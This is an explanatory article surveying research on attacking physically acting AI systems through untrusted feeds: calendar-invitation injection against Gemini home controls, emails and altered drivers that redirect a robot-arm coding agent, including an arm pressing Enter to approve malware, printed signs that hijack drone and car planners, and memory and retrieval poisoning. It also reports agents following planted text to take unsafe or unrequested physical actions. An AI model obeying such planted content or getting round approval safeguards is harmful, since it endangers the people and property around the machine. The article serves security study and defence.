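# Untrusted information feeds as a way to attack robots, vehicles and other physically acting AI systems

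## What does a physically acting system read from outside, and what makes that dangerous?

Robots, road vehicles, drones, smart homes and industrial controllers turn decisions into movement. Most of them base those decisions partly on information that someone else produced, such as a web page, an email, a road sign, a satellite signal or a traffic report. An outsider who can write or forge that information may be able to cause harm without breaking into the machine, because the machine's own software acts on the information.

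A *physically acting system* is any machine or controller whose decisions move or switch things in the world. An *information feed* is any stream of outside data that the system reads while running. Attacks through feeds cause two kinds of failure. The system either obeys an instruction it should have treated only as data, or accepts a false fact and responds as it should if the fact were true.

Machines have long depended on outside signals, but they now take in a wider range of material. Older robots took in structured goals, sensor readings and the output of a few fixed programs. Robots built on foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots) also take in free text, search results, stored conversations and messages from other machines. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Wuhan University, points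 out that such text can direct what a robot physically does once it enters the robot's control loop.

### The control loop

Liu and colleagues write that loop as a chain in which each stage feeds the next. With $t$ counting the rounds, it runs as follows:

1. A user sets a task, $u$.
2. The system collects observations $o_t$ from its cameras and other sensors. It also collects $m_t$: its history, its stored memory and whatever it has retrieved, for instance a web page.
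3. From these it builds a world state $s_t$, a working picture of where things are, where the machine itself is and what conditions hold.
4. It reasons over that picture ($h_t$) and forms a plan ($p_t$).
5. It turns the plan into something executable ($a_t$), such as a program or a command to a motor controller.
6. The machine moves ($r_{t+1}$) and the world changes ($x_{t+1}$).
7. The sensors take the next observation, and the next round begins.

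Not every machine has all these parts as separate components. A vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into robot movements, may have no world state or plan that an engineer could inspect. But in every design, information gains authority as it moves along the chain. A sentence from a web page is only text at step 2, but by step 5 something derived from it can drive a motor. A *trust boundary* is a point where information passes into a part of the system that gives it more authority.

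### Feeds in use in 2026

Robots can now receive web search results through their planning models. Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2 to developers on July 30, 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that plans tasks of many steps, hands the movements to a separate vision-language-action model, and can call Google Search or any function that a developer defines. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, adds that the model can use Google Calendar and read web addresses, and says it uses what it finds "to instruct its reasoning". This is a risk because the material it finds could contain an attacker's instructions. In Google's demonstration, the model directs Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack at a person's request. Google has thus documented a capability that any developer can use, but these sources don't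 show a fleet of robots already acting on search results.

Email and files can also influence a robot when a coding agent controls it. A coding agent is a language model that can use a computer's command line and files to write and run programs. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, connected such agents to a robot arm. The agent looks through a camera, then writes and runs control code, with no training specific to the robot. While doing this, it can read emails, web pages, local files and the values that the arm's driver software returns. One of those files sets the arm's joint limits, speed caps and gripper range, so the agent can rewrite the physical limits it works under. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, expects this kind of control to spread, because any internet-connected robot might need only a software update that gives a language model access to its sensors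 and motors. He adds that slow responses and uncertain reliability still limit these agents, and that the same connection could be open to hacking.

In homes, the machinery is simpler and far more common. Google lets users of its Gemini phone app switch lights, power outlets, heaters, fans, blinds and vacuum cleaners by asking. Its help page warns that these controls are for convenience only and shouldn't be relied on where a failure to start or stop could injure someone. Gemini cannot unlock a door. The warning is sensible, but an outlet switches whatever the owner has plugged into it. Amazon opened a browser version of its Alexa+ assistant to early-access customers in January 2026. They can upload documents, emails and recipe links, and the same window also has controls for lights, the thermostat and the door lock. Amazon also invites parents to forward emails from their children's school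 for a summary. One product now both reads material from strangers and controls devices in the home, though whether text in a forwarded email could operate the lock depends on how Amazon has separated the two functions.

Ordinary cars can use satellite positioning and maps for intelligent speed assistance, which helps a driver keep to the local limit. The European Union made it compulsory for new vehicles in 2022 and for existing model lines on July 7, 2024, according to the trade publication Just Auto. The technical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021). Under the text that the Council of the EU published, the car may obtain the limit by observing road signs and signals, from infrastructure signals or from electronic map data. Using map data also requires the car's position, to identify the road it is on. *Digital mapmaker launches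 Intelligent Speed Assistance map tool* (European Transport Safety Council, 2021) describes digital speed-limit maps linked to the vehicle's GPS location. Self-driving vehicles rely more heavily on both satellite positioning and maps. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts satellite receivers among such a vehicle's basic sensors and cloud-hosted high-definition maps among its outside services.

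Vehicles also send messages to roadside equipment. The Utah Department of Transportation (UDOT) has fitted buses and traffic signals with radios so that a late bus can request a longer green light. According to UDOT's *Transit Signal Priority*, the signal checks each request against set criteria, such as how far behind schedule the bus is, and holds the green for a few extra seconds if the request meets them. Buses request extra time on 14% to 24% of occasions, depending on direction, and get it for about a third of those requests. On one route in Provo, UDOT equipped 30 buses and 48 roadside units, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026). In UDOT's *Connecting the West Program*, which covers parts of Utah and Colorado, a snowplow that is clearing the road turns a red light green as it approaches.

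These feeds differ in who can write to them. Anyone can publish a web page or send an email, but a speed-limit map has a publisher who is accountable for it, and a bus needs particular equipment before a traffic signal will respond to it. The Utah buses' feed also has little authority, since a request can gain a few seconds of green light at most. The check on these requests still depends on accurate data, so if the bus supplies its own figure for lateness, a false figure passes as easily as a true one.

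### Where an attack enters and how it works

An *attack surface* is the set of points at which an adversary can first influence a system. Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the earliest trust boundary at which the adversary acts directly on the system and makes its information untrustworthy, and they treat everything after that as propagation. If a robot reads a planted note, forms a bad plan and swings its arm into a shelf, they classify the attack by where the note entered the system. Classifying it by outcome would place it under motor control and lead an investigator to look for a fault there. They record an attack as four separate items, $\langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle$: the first boundary compromised, the mechanism, the path the damage takes through the system, and the final effect.

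An attack's entry point and its mechanism need separate entries because neither determines the other. Planted instructions can come from the current user, a screen on the wall, a retrieved document or another robot, and a filter on retrieved documents won't stop instructions shown on the screen. The same error can also have different causes. A car can end up with the wrong speed limit because someone altered a sign, because the map holds a wrong entry, or because a false satellite position makes the car look up the neighbouring road. The driver sees the same wrong number each time, but a different organisation has to fix each cause.

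The separation matters most when two attacks look alike. If someone puts up a printed notice and the robot's camera reads it correctly, the fault is that the robot let the notice change its task. If someone disturbs the image so that the camera misreads it, the fault is in perception. A better vision system helps only with the disturbed image, and may make the notice attack worse by reading the notice more accurately.

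Liu and colleagues identify twelve such surfaces, and concede that assigning attacks to them takes judgement, especially for vision-language-action models, in which perception and action run together. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, group systems by capability instead. A face-recognition lock can only misperceive. A museum guide robot that holds conversations can also go wrong through language, and a self-driving car through its route planning. Machines with long-term memory and outside tools have the broadest attack surface. On that view, the feeds described above come with features that customers wanted, and a manufacturer that adds a calendar or a search tool also gives attackers another way in.

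### Orders and data in one stream

*Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in content that a language model reads during a task, so that the model follows them instead of its user. When the instructions are on a sign or come from a loudspeaker in the machine's surroundings, this is usually called *environmental injection*. Both work because of the way a language model receives its input.

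A conventional program keeps commands and data apart by construction. A weather program that expects a number in a certain field will reject a sentence there or fail to parse it; it will not carry the sentence out. A language model gets everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words: the developer's rules, the user's request, the web page and the model's own earlier reasoning. Sun and Zhang's formula for their robot-arm agent shows this plainly:

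$$a_t = \pi(I, o_{0:t}, c_{0:t})$$

The next program $a_t$ depends on the user's instruction $I$, all the camera images so far, and all the text $c$ that the agent's tools have returned, including emails. Nothing in this structure prevents the model from treating $c$ as instructions rather than information, so the model must have learned any separation between $c$ and $I$.

Developers try to teach a model whose instructions to follow by labelling text as coming from the user or from a tool, and by rewarding the model in training for using tool text without obeying it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal activity reflects these labels. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in five different labels in turn and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which label a passage had. Because the words were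 the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a conversation in an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when every word was labelled as user text, so style determined the result and the labels had almost no influence.

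This internal confusion is correlated with real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier showed the least confusion to 70% where it showed the most.

Models do not always obey what they read. In another of the same team's tests, plain planted commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. Ye and colleagues think this resistance comes largely from recognising familiar attacks, and they cite work in which human testers who adapt their approach reach success rates near 100%. If they are right, a low attack success rate on a known set of attacks is poor evidence of how a model will handle a new one. They tested models from the GPT-5 generation and earlier, but newer models are also vulnerable. In Sun and Zhang's simulated robot-arm tasks, injected text achieved the attacker's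 goal in more than 80% of the injection cases with every GPT-6 model they tried.

### False orders and false facts

An inspection drone is allowed to fly only when the wind is below 10 m/s. Before each flight, its software checks a public weather page. One morning the wind is 14 m/s.

Suppose first that the page gives the correct figure, but someone has added a line of text ordering the drone to fly anyway. If the drone takes off, it has lost *instruction integrity*, the property that only authorised parties can tell the system what to do. The drone had the right weather information but let a web page overrule the operator.

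Suppose instead that the page contains no order but falsely gives the wind as 6 m/s. The drone compares 6 with 10 and takes off. Every instruction it followed came from its operator, and it applied the rule correctly, but it has lost *fact integrity*, the property that its picture of the world has not been falsified.

The two cases share an entry point and an outcome, but a defence against one can be useless against the other. A perfect barrier that kept the system from treating web text as instructions would save the drone in the first case. It would not help in the second, because the page is supposed to supply a wind speed. A filter that searches for malicious language would fail there too, because "6 m/s" is not malicious. Liu and colleagues make this point about forged object positions and forged feedback from a robot's own movements. The planner can keep following its user's instructions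 and still produce the plan the attacker wants, using evidence that looks more innocent than any planted command.

The drone example also shows that much of this subject has nothing to do with language models. If the drone instead ran a short script that reads one number and compares it with 10, the planted order would be harmless because the script can't follow written instructions, but the false 6 would work as well as before. Satellite receivers, traffic signals and power-grid controllers mostly resemble the script.

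Some attacks combine injection with false information. In one of Sun and Zhang's cases, an email falsely gives 40 degrees as the maximum rotation of a robot arm's joint, when the true limit is 320, and the agent changes the arm's configuration to match. They class this as injection, and the agent does do something its user never asked for, but the email works by supplying a false fact about the hardware. Protecting the arm would take both a rule about who may change its limits and a trustworthy record of what those limits are.

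### What physical action adds

A chatbot's harmful answer has no physical effect until a person acts on it, whereas a robot's output goes on to drive motors. This makes a successful attack more dangerous, but it also gives attacks more ways to fail. Liu and colleagues note that many attacks that succeed as text fail as movement, because the arm cannot reach, a collision limit stops it or the robot lacks the skill. Counting every compliant reply as a physical success therefore overstates the risk.

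When an attack does succeed, though, its effects often cannot be undone. Feng and colleagues treat the ability to recover as a safety property separate from the ability to withstand attack, because physical actions are typically irreversible. Software can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot reverse a collision or a dropped load. Some harm also outlasts the session that caused it. Once Sun and Zhang's agent has saved a false joint limit, every later task runs under it, including tasks in which the agent reads no email.

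Physically acting systems also have little time to correct errors. Feng and colleagues note that the physics of a moving machine can amplify a failure before anything corrects it, and a safety check that takes several seconds may finish after a collision. Hansen and Xu report that when Gemini Robotics ER 2 has to pick out the moment at which something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it is off by 0.96 seconds on average. That is good for a video model, but a robot can still pour a fair amount of coffee in that time. Agents of the kind Isola describes run in a distant data centre, so the internet connection adds a delay to every command.

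Errors also affect what the machine reads later, because a wrong action changes what the camera sees next and the machine plans its next move from that view. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, study machines that predict the results of their actions before choosing one, and warn that a small corruption in the estimated state can grow through both the prediction and the movement. A safety check that relies on the same prediction may then approve a dangerous action with confidence.

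Suppose the drone flies at 15 m/s through the air and has travelled 900 metres downwind. If the weather page gives a wind speed of 6 m/s, the planner calculates that the drone will return at 9 m/s, taking 100 seconds, and reserves battery for that. But if the true wind speed is 14 m/s, the drone moves at only 1 m/s over the ground and takes 15 minutes to return. The false number read at take-off has led to a bad decision several steps later, even though that decision was made without checking the weather page.

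The same loop could have exposed the false data, however. On the way out, the drone's ground speed would have been 29 m/s instead of the 21 m/s its planner expected, and software that compared the two could have turned it round within seconds. That comparison relies on the drone's satellite position, so it protects the drone only if the attacker has not falsified that feed too.

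## Can a web page, email or calendar entry make a machine act?

Researchers have used calendar entries to make real home devices act, and emails to make a simulated robot arm act. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used calendar invitations to open an apartment's windows, switch on its boiler and turn on its lights. They attacked the version of Gemini, Google's AI assistant, that was publicly available at the time, and used only their own accounts.

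### From a meeting title to an open window

The attacker sends a calendar invitation to the victim's email address, with instructions to Gemini in the title. Gemini reads the title only when the victim asks about upcoming meetings. When the victim then thanks Gemini, the window opens.

Waiting for that second message let the attack get around one of Google's safeguards. Gemini's central language model, the orchestrator, plans the work and hands parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and so on. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, so a calendar agent that has just read a malicious title cannot call the home agent. Each agent also keeps its working text private and passes only its output to the orchestrator.

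The attack broke neither rule. But the calendar agent outputs a list of meetings with their titles, so the planted text reached the orchestrator, the one component with permission to start the home agent. When the user next wrote something, the orchestrator processed the new message together with the planted text and started the home agent. Google's restrictions on which component could act didn't limit whose text that component could act on. Because the action waits for the user's next message, it also looks like a response to the user.

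Whether a stranger can do this depends on the victim's calendar settings. Google lets users display invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have responded by email. Nassi and colleagues expect that most people never change the default. They add that the sender may be someone the known-senders setting would let through, such as the victim's spouse, boss or former friend. Some of their other attacks, such as starting a video call, also worked by email, but all three home-device demonstrations used calendar titles and the Gemini mobile app.

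### How the authors rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues rated 14 attack scenarios with a method they adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. A scenario's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy ratings. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Under their definitions, a scenario in which the attacker has a laptop, a computing degree, the victim's address and less than a day to prepare scores 3 for equipment, opportunity and preparation time, and 2 for expertise, knowledge of the target and how much the victim has to do. The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up is "very likely".

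The paper rates opening the windows as a critical risk, and the boiler and lights as high risks. The critical rating comes from the privacy risk, because someone could photograph the occupant. On safety alone, the windows would be rated "severe", because a burglar could climb in. The paper reports that 73% of the scenarios are high risk or above, but its list shows 10 of 14, or 71%.

"Very likely" in this scheme means easy to do. None of the six scores measures how often anyone tries such an attack, how many Gemini users own a motorised window, or how often a planted title fails. The paper documents demonstrations, with videos, but gives no success rate.

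The estimate of the risk that remains after defences is less reliable, because it rests on untested judgements about attackers. Nassi and colleagues assumed that, against five defences together, an attacker would need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and months to prepare. The scores then fall to 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, an average of 1.17, which counts as "unlikely" because it is just under 1.2. This lowers the risk to medium for the windows and to low for the boiler and lights. Raising the knowledge score from 0 to 1 would bring the average to 1.33 and return the windows to high risk. The success of the adaptive human testers whom Ye and colleagues cite also suggests that persistent attackers may not need the graphics processors.

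### What Google changed

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Google made three main changes, according to its statement on the researchers' project page. Gemini now asks for explicit approval before potentially risky operations, including device control. Google also improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier that filters out malicious instructions. It then reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held, but did not publish any rates. In the statement, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although a video shows one of the attacks opening a window.

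For physical devices, the approval step matters most because it can stop the window from opening even when the classifier has missed the planted text and the orchestrator has already acted on it. But the user has to read the question and notice that something is wrong. Nassi and colleagues also proposed a countdown with a cancel button, but left it out of their risk calculation because it puts the burden on the user, as approval prompts do to some extent.

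### Email and a robot arm

An approval prompt on a computer also relies on a person pressing the key. Sun and Zhang tested an attack in which an email leads a coding agent to have its robot arm press Enter while a dialog for installing malicious software is open on a screen. Agent software normally requires the user's approval for such an installation, but here the arm's keypress counts as that approval.

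That attack comes from ArmedAgent, a benchmark that Sun and Zhang published in November 2026. It has 36 cases in five scenarios: home appliances, an office, a laboratory, robot configuration and drawing. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs one of three GPT-6 models and controls a robot arm in a physics simulator. Human annotators watched each run and decided whether it ended in an unsafe state.

The cases fall into three groups. In the robustness group, a user makes an ordinary request that the scene makes dangerous, such as switching on a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. In the malicious-use group, the user directly asks for something harmful. In the injection group, the user's request is innocent, but the agent has to read text written by an attacker to complete it. That text arrives in an email, in a forged update from the arm's vendor, or in the values that the arm's driver software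 returns. The driver route is specific to robots. Many arms run on open-source software, so an attacker could distribute an altered driver as an improvement.

Sun and Zhang report percentages, which correspond to these counts of unsafe outcomes:

| Model and reasoning effort | Robustness | Malicious use | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, low | 12 of 17 | 4 of 8 | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-6-Astra, medium | 13 of 17 | 5 of 8 | 9 of 11 |
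| GPT-6-Astra, high | 16 of 17 | 7 of 7 | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 17 of 17 | 6 of 7 | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 14 of 17 | 5 of 7 | 9 of 11 |

Injection therefore succeeded in 81.8% to 90.9% of cases. (Three of the settings fit only 35 cases in total, with one malicious-use case missing.)

No model refused in any recorded run, either by declining or by explaining the risk and waiting for confirmation, which Sun and Zhang also count as a refusal. By their definitions, in the one or two injection cases that failed in each setting, the agent tried to do the harmful thing but couldn't, for instance because it handled the arm badly. The attacks' success rate was therefore limited by the agents' skill rather than their caution, and a more dexterous agent would probably complete more of them. Raising GPT-6-Astra's reasoning effort from low to high didn't help either. Its unsafe outcomes went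 from 26 in 36 cases to 33 in 35, and injections succeeded in 10 of 11 cases at both levels.

### How far the robot-arm result goes

With only eleven cases, the success rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 95% for 9 successes in 11, and about 62% to 98% for 10 in 11. The best and worst settings differ by a single case, so the table can't be used to rank the models on injection. The combined total of 47 successes in 55 runs looks firmer than it is, because each setting repeats the same eleven attacks. Sun and Zhang wrote those attacks by hand, and there is no reason to treat them as a representative sample of what an attacker might send.

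The meaning of "success" also varies. When an attack targets the arm's configuration file, Sun and Zhang count it as successful once the agent has saved the attacker's values, whether or not the arm moves. This is reasonable, because the arm will use those values in later tasks. But in their main example, a false joint limit only stops the arm from reaching part of its workspace. That may be a nuisance or lose a day's work, but it is much less serious than the arm hitting someone nearby. Sun and Zhang don't say how many of the eleven cases were of this kind, so it is unknown what share of the successes involved planted text causing a dangerous movement.

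Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks on a physical arm, once each, with GPT-6-Astra. It produced the harmful outcome every time, wetting a bare memory module in two tasks and drawing offensive material on a whiteboard in the other three. None of the five tasks involved injection. The trials show that unsafe behaviour in the simulator can carry over to hardware. Attacks through planted emails would probably carry over too, since the same agent writes the control code in both places, but Sun and Zhang haven't demonstrated this.

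Plain planted commands rarely worked on most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested, yet the ArmedAgent attacks succeeded against newer models in more than four cases out of five. The most likely reason is that these attacks resemble legitimate work. A user who asks an agent to deal with an email has given that email some authority, and a message about a joint limit looks like information the agent should use. Neither is true of an abrupt order to leak a file. Sun and Zhang didn't vary these features separately, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, training models to recognise hostile commands will do little against the attacks that matter most for robots, and designs that separate data from instructions become more important.

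### Navigation and driving agents

Two other studies report high numbers for machines that travel, but both start with the attacker's text already inside the system.

In *PINA*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Zhejiang University, attacked an agent that follows written directions through indoor scenes and another that plans drone flights. Their program, also called PINA, repeatedly rewrites a planted text, keeping the changes that most damage navigation in a simulated copy of the target. The rewritten text caused 75% of indoor missions and 100% of outdoor ones to fail, which average to the 87.5% given in the abstract. Putting a reminder of the original goal before each instruction reduced the indoor failure rate only to 68.8%.

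The indoor figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the agent navigated poorly even before the attack. Its score for reaching the goal by a short route fell from 14.3 to 3.6 out of 100, but its navigation error, a measure of how far it strayed, rose only from 8.49 to 8.76. The outdoor result is more convincing because that agent always succeeded without an attack, but Liu, He and colleagues counted any deviation from its path as a complete failure. The agents also ran on older models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the indoor tests), and none of the tests used a physical robot.

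In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models that predict a car's path from camera images. They added a fixed phrase to the models' text input for 5,689 frames of recorded driving from nuScenes, a public dataset. The phrase demanded a meaningless reply rather than a particular path, and its main effect was to stop the models from producing usable paths. Unusable outputs ranged from 673 frames for the most resistant system to 2,916, just over half, for the team's own.

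The test couldn't show what a car would do after an unusable output, because recorded footage doesn't react. A well-designed vehicle would switch to another planner or stop. The models were also fragile without an attacker. When Liao and colleagues inserted harmless passenger chatter, one system, OpenEMMA, failed on 2,919 frames, more than the 2,490 on which it failed under attack.

Their remedy, which adjusts the model on a small sample of test data before the evaluation, cut their own system's failures from 2,916 to 32. However, the model may have seen examples of the attack phrase during that adjustment. How it would handle an unfamiliar attack is an open question.

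Neither study shows how an attacker would get the text into the system. Liu, He and colleagues assume the attacker can write to the agent's input and build a lookalike of the target system. Liao and colleagues mention hacked cloud services, infotainment systems and navigation software as possible routes, but demonstrate none. Someone who had already broken into the software that writes a car's prompts might have more direct ways to interfere with the car. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested simulated household robots by inserting the text of a printed sign directly, and they call their success rates an upper bound for that reason. Nassi and colleagues needed much less access, since anyone can send an invitation.

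### Planted text on the open web

None of these studies delivered its attack through an ordinary web page, so the web is the least tested of the three routes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed 15,300 instances of planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page per 100,000 addresses. Most of them follow a few recurring templates. About 70% are in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata, so someone who opened the page to check it wouldn't see them. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) shows that a site can also recognise an AI agent and serve it different content from what people see.

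The count covers instructions to any AI that reads the web, so it is not evidence that anyone is targeting robots. In principle, a page should work as well as an email, because the model receives both as text from a tool. But an attacker can target a particular machine by sending its owner an email or invitation, whereas a page has no effect until a suitable machine reads it.

### When the text outlasts the task

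The invitation attack worked within a single conversation. Planted text lasts longer if the system saves it, or something derived from it, and uses that later. This can happen in three places: the documents that the system searches, the agent's long-term memory, and the machine's settings.

Retrieval-augmented generation means searching a collection of documents and giving the closest matches to a language model. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, distinguishes three uses of a poisoned document. It can supply false evidence, remain unused until a query contains a particular trigger, or carry instructions.

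Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested the trigger version on driving software in *AgentPoison*. They added a few malicious examples to the store of past cases that a language-model driving agent consults. When the agent's query contained the trigger, the store returned the malicious examples, and the agent tended to copy the action in them, such as a sudden stop. Without the trigger, it drove almost as well as before. Poisoning less than 0.1% of the store was enough for the attack to work on this agent and two others, which answered questions and handled health records. The attacker must be able to write to the store and get the trigger into the query, which is hard with a car. Chen and colleagues argue that write access is realistic where an agent relies on an outside service or an unchecked source such as Wikipedia.

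*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates close to 100% for attacks using poisoned knowledge, which made simulated cars accelerate towards obstacles and simulated home robots put knives on beds. However, the attacker had already trained the language model to misbehave when it met certain words, then published it for others to adopt. The poisoned document only triggers behaviour already in the model. The result shows a danger of downloading models from strangers, but it is little evidence of what a poisoned document could do to a model that nobody has tampered with.

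Long-term memory differs because the agent does the writing. An assistant that remembers a user's preferences, or lessons from earlier tasks, decides for itself what to keep from the material it reads. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides an attack into three stages. The agent must store something that preserves the attacker's meaning ($W$), a later request must bring that memory back ($R$), and the agent must then act on it ($U$). The chance of a complete attack is

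$$P(\text{attack}) = P(W)\,P(R \mid W)\,P(U \mid W, R)$$

If the stages of an attack succeed 80%, 50% and 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 24% of the time, but a paper that reported only the last stage would give 60%. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against confusing one stage's success rate with the whole attack's, although it also cites a success rate of over 80% for *AgentPoison*. Chen and colleagues give that figure in the *AgentPoison* abstract, but their detailed results put retrieval at 82% and the complete attack at 63%.

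Suppose the inspection drone from the earlier example had a planner with a memory. The planner reads a forged page that describes a site as sheltered, and saves a note that wind is rarely a problem there. Weeks later, it retrieves the note while planning a flight to the same site. By then the page may be gone, and a filter that looks for suspicious outside text would miss the note because the planner wrote it in its own words.

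Tests on software agents support this. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of 50.46% for six classes of memory attack on two agents. Agents that read and wrote memory more freely were easier to attack, and existing defences against prompt injection protected them only partly. The study attributes the problem partly to agents retrieving memories without checking where they came from. *MemoryDojo* (2026), the newest of these benchmarks, follows a poisoned observation through different memory systems and measures how widely the attacker's behaviour recurs in later tasks. Before the invitation attacks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had planted a lasting entry in the saved information of Gemini, a commercial product. Nassi and colleagues cite his work but did not repeat it.

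All of that evidence comes from software. No study here has shown a robot reading planted text in one task, storing it as a memory and moving dangerously because of it in another. Li and colleagues raise the possibility that poisoned personal memories could make a robot repeat unsafe actions. The driving and household results come from datasets and simulators, with attackers who could write to the store or had tampered with the model.

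The configuration file in ArmedAgent is the closest thing to a demonstration on a robot. The control software applies the file's saved limits in every later task, without the model having to retrieve them or make another decision. A change to the file therefore persists more reliably than a poisoned memory, but it is also easier to repair, because an owner can compare a joint limit with the manufacturer's figure and restore it. A poisoned memory may no longer resemble the text it came from, and it would remain after the original email was deleted.

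## Can words in a robot's surroundings take over its task?

Printed words can redirect a robot, although most of the evidence comes from simulators and photographs. An attacker only has to put a sign where the robot's camera will see it, and doesn't need the owner's email address or access to a network.

In these attacks, the system reads the sign correctly, but its planner treats the words as a command. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a small robotic vehicle faced an obstacle, a second vehicle with a printed sign on it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes images as well as text, chose the first vehicle's actions. It described the obstacle, read the sign and noted that driving forward could cause a collision. It then took the sign as evidence that driving forward was safe, and told the vehicle to go.

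### Signs for drones and cars

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI means AI that controls a physical machine. Burbano and colleagues tested it on three tasks. A drone chose between two rooftops for an emergency landing. DriveLM, a driving system built on a vision-language model, chose a car's next action from street photographs. CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, searched for a local police department's patrol car. The team added signs to the images and counted how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

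With GPT-4o, the signs succeeded on 72.8% of landing images, 81.8% of driving images and 92.0% of tracking images, and they worked about as well on images that the team had not used to prepare them. (The paper's introduction gives 95.5% as the best tracking result, but the highest figure in the detailed results is 92.5%, for the open-weight model InternVL2.5.) When the team ran the landing task as a continuous simulated flight, the drone always landed on the clear roof if there was no sign, but with a sign it headed for the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

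InternVL2.5 often gave the attacker's answer even when there was no sign. On new driving images it did so 33% of the time, and adding the sign raised this only to 51%, so much of its attack success rate is its ordinary error rate. On the same images, the sign raised GPT-4o's rate from 2% to 82%, so nearly all of GPT-4o's attack success rate is due to the sign.

A sign with a plain written order often fails. In two of the team's driving examples, someone held up a sign telling the car to continue, but DriveLM still stopped for the pedestrians crossing the road. One of those signs succeeded after the team changed its colours but not its words. Using plain black-and-white signs cut the attack's success rate from 72.8% to 25.5% on the landing task, but only from 92.0% to 86.5% on the tracking task. How much preparation an attacker needs depends heavily on the task.

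Burbano and colleagues also assumed a well-prepared attacker, who couldn't touch the vehicle or its software but could test signs on the same model beforehand and knew the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. They argue that an attacker could get these instructions from product documentation, which often discloses them, or from leaks. That may be true of a mass-market product, but a company's own warehouse robots would be harder to study in advance.

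On the small real vehicle, GPT-4o decided to proceed in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle, 92.5% when it was to one side, and 4.3% when there was no sign. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 54% with the sign on the obstacle, 42% with it to one side, and 17% with no sign. The team scored these decisions on photographs from the vehicle's camera, in varied light and positions, so the figures are rates of wrong decisions, not collisions.

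Burbano and colleagues call all of these attacks command hijacking, but only the driving signs contained orders. The landing sign labelled the dangerous roof as safe and the tracking sign labelled a civilian car as a police car, so both were attacks on fact integrity. A planner that ignored every order on a sign would still land on the dangerous roof.

A robot also cannot ignore all written words. Burbano and colleagues note that road workers direct traffic with signs, and that self-driving cars already struggle to understand these workers. A robot in a public street has to accept some information from strangers, and nobody can give it a list of the people entitled to put up a notice. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the robot must judge whether an instruction suits its situation and mission. That seems right, but the standard is demanding, since GPT-4o identified the danger when it faced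 the obstacle and still chose to go.

### Which notes a planner obeys

Whether a planner obeys a note depends largely on who the note claims to come from. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a robot arm's workspace, which held plastic fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets. They placed either one of 20 printed attack notes or a harmless one on the table. They gave each photograph and a sorting command to three models, which replied with an item to pick up and a basket to put it in, but the arm never moved.

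Across 5,670 trials, the attack notes produced the attacker's choice 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, while the harmless note never produced it.

These averages depend on the mix of notes. Notes that looked like ordinary labels failed every time on every model, while notes that claimed to come from the system, an operator or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator had phrased the command. An attacker would have no reason to use the kinds that fail, so the 57% to 80% range shows better than the averages how exposed those two models were.

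More detailed commands did not protect the robot, and they made it more vulnerable to notes meant to rewrite the sorting rule. Such notes never worked when the operator named only a destination, but when the operator spelled out the rule, they succeeded in 38% of trials with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite.

In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models read the text and knowingly deferred to it, which fits the example of GPT-4o and the obstacle. But the percentage is weaker evidence of how the models reached their decisions than it appears. The required format put the explanation after the choice, and a model that has just picked the wrong basket has little except the note to justify it with.

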